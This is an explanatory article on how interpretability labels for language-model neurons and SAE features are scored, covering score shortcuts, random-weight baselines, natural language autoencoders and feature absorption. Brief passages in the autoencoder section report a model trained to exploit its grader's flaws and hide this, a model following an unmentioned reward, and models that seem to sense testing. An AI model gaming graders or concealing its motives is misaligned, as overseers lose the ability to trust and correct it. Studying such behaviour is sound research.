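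Some of the labels were certainly bad. OpenAI got higher scores by using more capable models to write the labels, and by asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its label after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

The neurons themselves also contributed to the low scores. In layer 10, where neurons averaged 0.147, the researchers searched for directions, or mixtures of neurons, that would be easier to explain. They labelled a random direction, adjusted it to match the scorer's predictions more closely, and repeated the process. The resulting directions averaged 0.718. This figure overstates how explainable the directions are, because the search was designed to raise the score, but the gap is hard to explain if the explainer was the only problem. OpenAI suggests that a neuron might be polysemantic, or might represent a single concept that people have no word for.

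A feature can also have a clear pattern that the test doesn't look for. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of its input. Its detection score was 0.6. And sometimes the scorer makes a mistake, as it probably did with the expert's label for "so far", "thus far" and "to date".

Chance adds another difficulty. In a July 2026 study, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features, on a scale where 1 means all of it and values near 0 mean almost none:

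| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.35 and 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 and 0.44 | 0.75 and 0.85 | 0.30 and 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.24 and 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores are stable when the wording changes but not when new examples are drawn, and fuzzing scores are unreliable in both cases. This instability doesn't show in the averages. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. Each corpus had only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, so larger samples might give steadier results. Still, a low score from a single draw is weak evidence about any particular feature.

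### FADE: separating the ways a label can fail

One response is to replace the single score with several that fail for different reasons. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four.

Clarity tests whether the label is precise enough to reproduce the feature's activity. A language model writes new passages from the label, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on them with its activations on ordinary text:

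$$\text{clarity} = \big|\,2 \times P(\text{new passage has the higher activation}) - 1\,\big|$$

The probability is the share of pairs in which the new passage has the higher activation, when every new passage is paired with every ordinary one. If the activations are 8, 5 and 1 on the new passages and 0, 0 and 2 on the ordinary ones, the new passage has the higher activation in eight of the nine pairs, so the probability is 0.89 and clarity is 0.78.

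Responsiveness uses the same formula but only natural text. A language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the labelled concept. The researchers discard borderline cases and compare activations on passages with and without the concept.

Purity uses the same ratings to measure how exclusive strong activations are to the concept. To calculate it, the researchers rank the passages from strongest to weakest activation. At each passage that contains the concept, they work out what share of the passages up to and including that one contain it. Purity is the average of these shares, a measure known as average precision.

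Responsiveness and purity can differ sharply. For example, only two of 100 rated passages might contain the concept, and they might rank third and fourth by activation. Each has a higher activation than 96 of the 98 passages without the concept, so responsiveness is 0.96. But the top two passages are about something else and would be false alarms if the feature were used to detect the concept. Purity is therefore only (1/3 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.42.

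Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept. Puri and colleagues try several strengths, take the highest share of continuations that contain the concept, $R_{\max}$, and compare it with the share when the feature is set to zero, $R_0$:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

An increase from 10% to 40% would give 0.3 / 0.9, or 0.33. The formula can't detect a feature that suppresses a concept.

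The pattern of scores points to what went wrong. In the four cases that Puri and colleagues use to illustrate this:

- A feature for the expression "under someone's belt" had the label "belt". Clarity was low, because most sentences about belts don't activate the feature, but responsiveness and purity were high. The label needs to be more precise.
- A feature responded strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowered both clarity and purity.
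- A label captured a feature's main concept, but purity was low because the feature was polysemantic. A better description of the main concept would not fix this.
- A label was too broad, which made both responsiveness and purity low.

Puri and colleagues also compared their own labels with Neuronpedia's for features of a Gemma-2-2B SAE with about 16,000 features. With their labels, average clarity rose from 0.43 to 0.57, responsiveness from 0.67 to 0.78 and purity from 0.60 to 0.69. The features hadn't changed, so at least part of the earlier shortfall came from the labels. The comparison somewhat favours the new labels, because they had used FADE to improve the prompts that produced the labels.

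Simulation misses some of these problems. Puri and colleagues selected the top 10% of existing labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by simulation score. These had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the full set, and worse purity.

FADE also has weaknesses. Clarity and responsiveness are rescaled versions of AUC, a standard statistic and one of the metrics that failed the checks by Oikarinen and colleagues. Purity is close to a metric that passed, but van der Ben and colleagues found that the random draw of examples accounted for more than 60% of its variation in both models. All four measures start from a label, so if they are all low, the label may be completely wrong or the feature may have no pattern to describe.

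### Scoring a feature without a label

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this problem by removing the label from the test. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell text that activates it from other text after seeing some examples, even if no one can put the pattern into words.

In their main test, intruder detection, a judge sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. All five have marked tokens, but the choice of tokens is arbitrary in the intruder. The judge has to pick the intruder, so random guessing is right 20% of the time.

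Paulo and Belrose were the human judges for 105 features of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the activating passages came from the strongest tenth of the feature's activations. A third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

Language models largely agreed with them about which features were interpretable. The rank correlation between human accuracy and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.83. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87, though each person saw only three to five questions per feature. Where people and models differed, people mostly found the features easier, so there is little sign that the models relied on patterns too obscure for people to see. But the choice of model matters. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, and its scores had a correlation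 of 0.52 with the human ones.

A cheaper test, example embedding scoring, works like the embedding test but uses a small model to compare passages with each other instead of with a label. For an activating passage $q$, it compares the similarity to $N$ other activating passages $e^+$ with the similarity to $N$ non-activating ones $e^-$:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_i \cos(q, e_i^+) - \sum_i \cos(q, e_i^-)\Big)$$

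The test makes the corresponding comparison for a non-activating passage. The score is high if passages are reliably closer to their own group.

Paulo and Belrose then compared each automated test with human accuracy at finding intruders:

| Automated test | Needs a label? | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Example embedding | No | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | No | 0.75 |
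| Detection | Yes | 0.48 |

Fuzzing did as well as the label-free tests, which suggests that the label did not limit the fuzzing score for most of these features. Detection scores seem to depend much more on something other than the feature, such as the label or how the scorer reads it. Example embedding achieved its result only after extra training on features that already had high fuzzing and detection scores. Without that training, its correlation with human accuracy was 0.42.

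Intruder detection helps locate the fault when used alongside an ordinary score. If judges can easily find the intruder but the label scores badly, the label probably needs rewriting. If both scores are low, a new label written from the same kind of examples is unlikely to help.

Even then, the feature may have a pattern that is visible only in passages longer than 32 tokens, or only in the model's output, as with the reputation feature. A high intruder score doesn't mean that one description will cover all of a feature's activity. In a variant of the test, all five passages activated the feature, but the intruder did so at a different strength. When four passages came from the strongest tenth and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

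## What a high score shows

A high score suggests that a label helped the scorer work out where the feature is active. But the score alone doesn't show how much the label helped, because the scorer might have done nearly as well without it, or with another feature's label.

### Scoring without reading the label

An explanation-free rule predicts the answers in a scoring test without using the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (October 2026), Xupeng Chen tried several such rules on Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests. The simplest is to answer yes whenever a passage's centre token is marked. On 1,001 stored runs for 500 random GPT-2 Small features, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had read the labels averaged 0.838.

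The rule works because Neuronpedia centres its stored examples on the peak activation, which falls on the centre token in 91.3% of activating passages. The software then marks every token with at least 0.3 of the passage's maximum activation, which always includes the peak. Non-activating passages have no peak, so the software marks randomly chosen positions instead. But it restarts its random-number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks keep landing in the same places, and almost never on the centre.

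The number of marks also indicates whether a passage activates the feature. Non-activating passages have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones have 1.9. The software bases the number of marks in non-activating passages on all the tokens where the feature is active, including weakly active ones that it leaves unmarked in the activating passages. A rule that only counts marks scored 0.969.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and had to infer which version produced the runs. A wrong guess would change only where the marks fall in non-activating passages. If those marks fell at random, about a fifth of these passages would have a marked centre (3.6 marks over 17 tokens), and the centre rule's accuracy would drop to 0.880. That is still above the scorers' average, but the rule would beat the scorer on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, so its advantage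 would no longer be clear. The counting rule would still score 0.969 because it ignores positions.

Other test sets have different shortcuts. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma-2-2B use longer passages in which the peak can be anywhere, and the centre rule scores only 0.552 on them. Counting marks scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the scorers, though this is based on only 27 runs on 12 features. The current version of Delphi always marks the position three-quarters of the way through a non-activating passage. Only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there, so answering yes when that position is unmarked scores 0.978. Delphi also reuses a random seed when it selects passages, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test passages for every feature.

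A scorer can also earn much of a simulation score by recognising the right passages, even if it can't find the right tokens within them. OpenAI's published files for GPT-2 XL list first the five passages that activate each neuron most strongly. For a sample of 400 neurons, predicting activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else gave an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the labels. GPT-4 didn't see the passages in that order, so it can't have used the order to make its predictions.

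Chen also worked out the best that any rule based only on marks can do:

$$\text{best balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big)$$

$P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities of each pattern of marks in activating and non-activating passages. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if these probabilities are identical and 1 if the two kinds of passage share no pattern. Suppose 90% of activating passages have two marks and the rest have four, while all non-activating passages have four. TV is then 0.9, and the best possible accuracy is 0.95. If the software drew the marks for non-activating passages from the patterns found in activating ones, TV would be 0 and any rule that uses only the marks would score 0.5. Chen derived this remedy from the formula but did not build a test set with it.

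### Whether scorers use the shortcuts

The scorers may not have used this shortcut. The most direct evidence comes from the rare passages where a scorer that followed the centre rule would be wrong. In stored runs for 50 features, Chen found 16 such passages for each of three scorers. Eleven were activating passages with an unmarked centre, and the scorers correctly accepted nine, nine and ten of them. The other five were non-activating passages with a marked centre, and all three scorers correctly rejected every one.

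This is reassuring about the centre token, although the sample is small. It is less clear whether scorers use the number of marks. They tended to do better on features where the counting rule also did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. That could mean they used the count, or that some features are easier for both the scorers and the rule.

A more general check is to shuffle the labels, so that each feature is scored with another feature's label. The passages and marks stay the same, so any drop in the score must come from the label's content. Chen ran this check on 64-token passages of ordinary web text, cut so that the peak could fall anywhere, using Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, as the scorer. Over 49 features, the average simulation score was 0.331 with the real label and 0.013 with a shuffled one. The best rule based on position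 alone scored 0.015. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as the scorer, the scores were 0.194 with real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

So the labels carry information about their features. But the check is easy to pass, because the real label only has to score higher than an unrelated one. "Science fiction" would be a poor label for the Star Wars feature, yet it would score far higher than "names of vegetables".

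Jev's scores also depended on the test set. Its scores for the same 49 features averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's stored passages, and 44 of the features scored higher there than on web text. The shortcut may not be the reason, because the two sets also differ in passage length and in how many passages activate the feature. Jev ranked the features similarly on both sets (rank correlation 0.732). These results give good reason to distrust the absolute level of a score, but they don't show that published rankings of features are wrong.

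The danger is greater if researchers train a scorer on such data. Chen trained a small model on stored passages from 360 features, and it scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. An identical model trained without labels scored 0.438, which is 83% as high. On ordinary web text, the model trained with labels scored only 0.193. Chen recommends that researchers always report the score alongside that of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation, which would make such failures easy to spot.

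### Labels for models that have learned nothing

A label can pass all these checks even if the feature reflects nothing that the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the models' learned weights with random numbers of similar size. In one version they kept the learned embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. In another they used Pythia's own weights from before training. They trained SAEs on each version and used Llama 3.1 70B to label and score 100 features per SAE.

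The fuzzing and detection scores for the random models were often close to those for the trained ones. The gap nearly disappeared in the larger models but was wider in the smallest ones, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap in their one-layer model.

Features from a model with random weights can score well because the model still processes the same token in much the same way each time, so an SAE can devote a feature to that token. In one random version of Pythia-6.9B, the strongest examples for a feature all peaked on the word "tasks", and its label described nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs. A label like this can predict the feature's activity quite well and deserve a high score, even though a model with random weights can't use the concept of a task.

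As a control, Heap and colleagues took a trained model and gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. This left nothing consistent for an SAE to find, and the scores fell almost to chance. The result is also indirect evidence that scorers don't rely on the marks. If the version of Delphi used in this experiment placed marks as the current one does, the control passages had the same shortcut, and a scorer that used it would have done well on them.

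The features of trained and random models did differ, but the scores didn't show it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $i$. A feature that is active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. Some features of the trained models had both high entropy and a high score, so one label correctly predicted activity on many different words.

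Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score can't show that SAEs have found learned features in trained models. They don't conclude that SAEs fail to find them. When reading a single label, it helps to check how varied the activating tokens are. A feature active only on the word "deception" could earn a high score with the label "deception", and an SAE could find one just like it in an untrained model.

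### Why some metrics miss labels that are too broad

Balanced accuracy is one of the metrics that failed the checks by Oikarinen and colleagues. It barely penalises a label that is too broad when the feature is rarely active, as most SAE features are.

Suppose a feature is active on 10 passages out of 10,000, and its label matches those 10 plus 10 others. The label's hit rate is 1 and its correct-rejection rate is 9,980 / 9,990, or 0.999, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995. Yet the feature is inactive on half of the passages the label matches. The F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of matched passages on which the feature is active, is 0.67, compared with 1 for a perfect label.

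Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern in real neurons. When they doubled the number of cases a correct label covered, balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54% of neurons. Pearson correlation fell for 99.9% of them when calculated on a uniform sample, but for only 60% on a top-and-random sample.

They also tested the metrics on neurons with a known function, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one category. A good metric should give the right label a higher score than the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. Balanced accuracy reached 0.80.

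Uniform sampling is therefore better, but for a feature as rare as the Star Wars one, 50 random passages of 128 tokens would contain only one or two tokens that activate it. Writing new passages to match the label avoids this problem, but those passages cover only some of what the label describes. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that these tests therefore have the opposite bias, favouring labels that are too narrow.

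### How much depends on the procedure

Researchers often use average scores to argue that one SAE design is better than another. Van der Ben and colleagues, who found that individual scores change with the random draw of examples, also compared three designs and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the design, the corpus, the draw, the explainer and the wording of the label.

The SAE's design had little effect on the scores. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. The design mattered most for detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 11% of the variation and the corpus for 50%. The gap between designs also depended on the test. The largest gap between two designs on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations in simulation, but the same two designs were practically tied in fuzzing. If two papers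 report different average scores for their SAEs, the scoring procedure could easily explain the difference.

The results are worse when scores are used to choose features. In simulation and detection scoring, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw of examples overlapped with those from another about as much as two random selections would. A researcher who picks the ten "most interpretable" features for a steering experiment is therefore choosing largely by chance. Comparing the labels doesn't reveal the problem, because their wording stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot.

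A change in score between corpora is harder to interpret. A feature that responds to computer code should score differently on Wikipedia, and that difference would reflect a real property of the feature. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the top ten in simulation also differed between the Pile and C4, two broad collections of general text.

Other measures of SAE quality don't establish what a high score shows. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted simulation to SAEs for image models and checked it against people's judgements. The standard measures correlated neither with the simulation score nor with one another.

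### Judging a description by reconstruction

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes a model's whole activation at one token without first dividing it into features. The method uses a different standard of success, under which a description counts as good if a second network can rebuild the activation from it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made both halves of the NLA from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only that text and produces a new activation. Training rewards the pair for making the new activation close to the original, and the researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

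$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt activations}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean}}$$

A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1, and always guessing the mean activation has an FVE of 0. If guessing the mean has an error of 1 and the NLA has an error of 0.3, the FVE is 0.7.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both halves on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training for reconstruction, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original writing style, raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

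The descriptions also became more informative during training, although some gains were small. On a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction, so the researchers found little sign that the verbalizer's text carried information in a private code.

But many specific statements were false. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. According to *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, the Opus 4.6 descriptions were right about themes 64% of the time but about details only 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for recurring themes and to confirm anything important by other means.

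### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) raised the main objection in October, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose a description says that an activation goes with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, removing the second part, or replacing it with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

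Two experiments support them. The first, in *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained one NLA normally and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. The normal NLA reached an FVE of 0.70. The other reached 0.68, even though 99.3% of its claims were still false or implausible.

The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may have been enough for their score. A third NLA, trained only on the part of the summary about the end of the passage, reached 0.67. In another test, the researchers added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and it disappeared early in training. Training for reconstruction therefore removed useless text, but it didn't remove false text. The result comes from one small model and a small training set,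 so it may not carry over to larger NLAs. The normally trained NLA was also poor, with only 7.6% of its claims plausible.

The second experiment, in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), tested the effect of a single false claim in a description. Given a description, a model picked the right activation out of 40 in 95% of cases. But changing one claim to a false one increased the reconstruction error, measured as an angle, by only 0.06 degrees. Substituting a description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

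Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do have some evidence that reconstruction rewards true claims. When they deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one. The effect was noisy, and they call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. Šekrst and Geld reply that all these claims were about the input text, so the test doesn't cover claims about what the model is doing. They also point out that the rate of false claims stayed flat during training, though it should have fallen if reconstruction rewarded truth. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased during standard training. They limited the increase by training descriptions to distinguish between distributions of possible activations instead of rebuilding a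 single one.

The best reply to the objection is that NLA descriptions have held up in tests that don't depend on the reconstruction score. In one test, researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 in a prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user then asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's real activation at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit contained nothing about producing odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making particular words more likely. The behaviour itself was fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

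Descriptions have also led people to facts they could check. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA described the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another test, AI agents investigated a model trained to exploit known flaws in its grading system and to hide this. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without seeing the training data, but SAEs did not reliably help. Since the test had a right answer, it is good evidence that the descriptions can be useful. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights rather than the activation.

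Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited descriptions affected the model. They argue that the intervention tested the description, and that a description with the same reconstruction score could have failed. They are right about this, and Anthropic also advises seeking independent confirmation. They also question what the interventions establish. The activation in the number experiment might be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain kind of answer, and the edit would work in each case. This second doubt applies equally to NLAs and to an SAE feature that passes a steering test.

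This matters most where there is no known answer to check a description against. According to some NLA descriptions, a model thinks it is being tested, even when its output gives no hint of this. Such descriptions became more common when researchers steered the model towards that idea, and tended to become less common when they made the test more realistic. Šekrst and Geld respond that an activation that tracked only how artificial a prompt looks would behave the same way.

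They propose a check based on Anthropic's own method: edit the part of the description about what the activation does, rebuild the activation, and steer the model with the difference. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, reconstruction gives no support for that part. The reconstruction error can't replace this check, because an edit can move the rebuilt activation without changing its error much. In the experiment with single false claims, the movement was almost at right angles to the existing error. If a rebuilt activation is 10 units from the original and moves 1 unit at right angles to that error, its distance becomes √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05. Steering would use that movement, but someone would still have to specify in advance a change in the model's output that should occur if the description is true but not if a rival description is.

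## Inputs on which labels fail

A label is a prediction about when its feature is active, and it can be wrong in two ways. A miss occurs when text fits the label but the feature is silent. A stray activation occurs when the feature is active on text that doesn't fit. If the Star Wars feature were silent on a review of "The Empire Strikes Back", that would be a miss. If it were active on a Star Trek script, that would be a stray activation. The two rates have different denominators:

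$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{passages that fit the label but leave the feature silent}}{\text{all passages that fit the label}}$$

$$\text{stray rate} = \frac{\text{activating passages that do not fit the label}}{\text{all activating passages}}$$

Misses matter most to an auditor who relies on a "deception" feature for warnings, because deception can go unflagged. Stray activations are the bigger problem for a researcher who reads the labels of the features active on a prompt to learn what the model has represented, because some of those labels won't fit the prompt.

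### Why ordinary scoring overlooks misses

The activating passages in a scoring test can reveal stray activations but not misses, because the feature is active on all of them. A miss can appear only if one of the non-activating passages happens to fit the label.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, worked out how rarely this happens in OpenAI's simulation test, which used five top excerpts and five random ones. Take a neuron that is active on "2000" and silent on "2001", with a label that names both years. If a fraction $n$ of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one random excerpt exposes the error is

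$$1 - (1 - n)^5 \approx 5n$$

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that the test includes such an excerpt is about 0.5%. The label will almost certainly get a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't activate on one of the two years the label names. With 50 random excerpts, the chance would still be only about 5%.

A test for misses has to start from the label. The tester finds or writes text that fits the label, then checks whether the feature is active on that text, as FADE does for its responsiveness score.

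### An early test on neurons

Huang and colleagues ran such a test on 300 of the labels that GPT-4 wrote for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They picked the 300 at random from the small minority of labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8.

To look for misses, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each one in a sentence. To look for stray activations, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text fitted the label. They checked the sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid. Because GPT-3.5 is unreliable on spelling, they used a program for labels about spelling.

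On average, 36% of the phrases that fitted a label didn't activate its neuron, and half of the phrases that activated a neuron didn't fit its label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, labelled "color-related words", activated on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". It also activated in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

Huang and colleagues report these results as a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. (Studies that treat the feature as a detector of the concept swap the two terms.) The F1 score averaged 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons, so the labels were informative. Labels with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), but all the simulation scores fell between 0.8 and 1, which would make a relationship hard to detect.

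The stray rate is probably too high, because any activation above zero counted and weak activations are much noisier than strong ones. The same rule lowers the miss rate, since even a faint activation counted as a success.

Some errors are hard to classify because the label is vague. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the words "related to". If a neuron labelled "mentions of pizza and related food items" doesn't activate on "mozzarella", it's unclear whether that is a miss. It's also unclear whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers a question mark. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their test, and they suggest that labels might be better written in a programming language than in English.

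The researchers also tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model uses. In one type of task, the model completes a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced a neuron's activation with the value it has when the prompt says 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They did this for groups of neurons with similar labels, on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, and compared the results with those for random groups of the same size.

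Neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as random ones, except on tasks with numbers, where they had somewhat more. Neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words had a far greater effect than either. So the model used some of its neurons for these tasks, but the labels were a poor guide to which ones. No single neuron changed the model's answers in any task tested.

### Similar text that leaves a feature silent

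Labels should work better for SAE features than for neurons, which are often polysemantic. An SAE feature can still fail to activate on an input that fits its label, either because the label is too broad or because the feature has gaps that no natural description would predict. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) isolated the second cause in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by testing features without using their labels.

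For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini read 15 activating examples, each containing the activating token and the ten tokens on either side of it, and wrote ten new texts with the same properties. Given several sentences that mention watermelon, for instance, it might write a recipe for watermelon sorbet. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. From a sample of 10,000 features, the researchers kept those with at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens. They also required that at least 90% of a feature's examples still activate it when shortened, so that missing context could not explain a failure. These two requirements left 2,061 features.

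Most of these features had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. Sensitivity correlated only weakly with the interpretability score (0.24), so a reader can't infer one from the other.

To check whether the failures arose because GPT-4.1-mini had written texts that didn't really match, people compared texts with a feature's activating examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated to the examples.

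These features may respond to a narrower pattern that people don't notice. The labels would still fail, because a person who can't tell the two groups of text apart can't write a label that separates them.

Tian and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4.1-mini the feature's automated label along with the examples. In these preliminary runs, the new texts activated the feature less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

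Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The same trend appeared in all seven SAE designs tested. All these figures are probably too high, because the filters removed rare features and those that depend on longer passages. At the largest size, the filters removed 79% of the features.

### How "state" went missing from "sta"

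In one kind of miss, a feature is silent on some inputs that fit its label, and a second feature is active on them instead. Feature 13143 in layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B is active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". Feature 13256 is active only on "state". An expert who tried out DECODE noticed the gap when it displayed the two features side by side.

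Each label looks right when read alone. The examples for feature 13256 all contain "state", so the label "references to 'state'" describes them perfectly. The examples for feature 13143 all begin with "sta", and nothing in them shows that "state" is an exception. A scoring test would reveal the exception only if its non-activating passages included "state" and the scorer applied the label literally.

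Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and traced it to the sparsity term in the SAE's loss. When one concept always comes with another, as "state" always comes with "begins with 'sta'", the SAE can activate fewer features by representing both concepts with one.

A toy SAE shows the reduction in the sparsity term. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 if a word begins with "sta" and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the word is "state" and 0 otherwise. Then "station" has activation (1, 0) and "state" has activation (1, 1). The solution a person would want has one feature with direction (1, 0) and another with direction (0, 1). Both are active on "state" at strength 1, so the sparsity term for that word is $2\lambda$.

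If the second feature's direction is instead (0.71, 0.71), which also has length 1, it rebuilds (1, 1) by itself at a strength of 1.41, and the sparsity term falls to $1.41\lambda$. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so training favors the one with the smaller sparsity term. The first feature's activation must now be 0 on "state", which the encoder achieves by using the row (1, −1) for that feature. This row gives 1 − 0 = 1 on "station" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "state". Training has therefore built the exception into the feature, and more activating examples won't remove it.

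Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second concept occurred only with the first, the first feature stopped activating wherever the second was active, while the other two features were unaffected.

The researchers also examined a real case in Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 in layer 3 is active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which has its own feature, 1085. The model can still spell "short", so the researchers looked for where it gets the first letter. Feature 1085's direction points only about a fifth as much towards "starts with S" as feature 6510's does, but feature 1085 is about five times as strong on "short" as feature 6510 would normally be, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing feature 1085 damaged the model's ability to name the first letter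 far more than removing any other feature. After the researchers took the "starts with S" part out of feature 1085, removing the feature had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Larger and sparser SAEs had more of it. Their measure is conservative because it counts only cases where the main feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly replaces it.

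Kim and colleagues compared only where the "sta" and "state" features were active, so their pair is consistent with absorption but doesn't prove that absorption occurred. Such pairs seem uncommon in that SAE, where the three experts' final counts ranged from 18 to 57 of its 16,384 features. These counts are probably too low, because a classifier extended the experts' judgements to pairs they hadn't seen and missed many splits.

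Even a few exceptions to a label can cause trouble, because they are hard to guess. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that activates on 95% of the words it should and misses an arbitrary 5%. Similarly, a "deception" feature might miss a common type of lie that has its own feature. An auditor could catch the missing cases by monitoring both features, but couldn't tell from the first label that the second feature exists.

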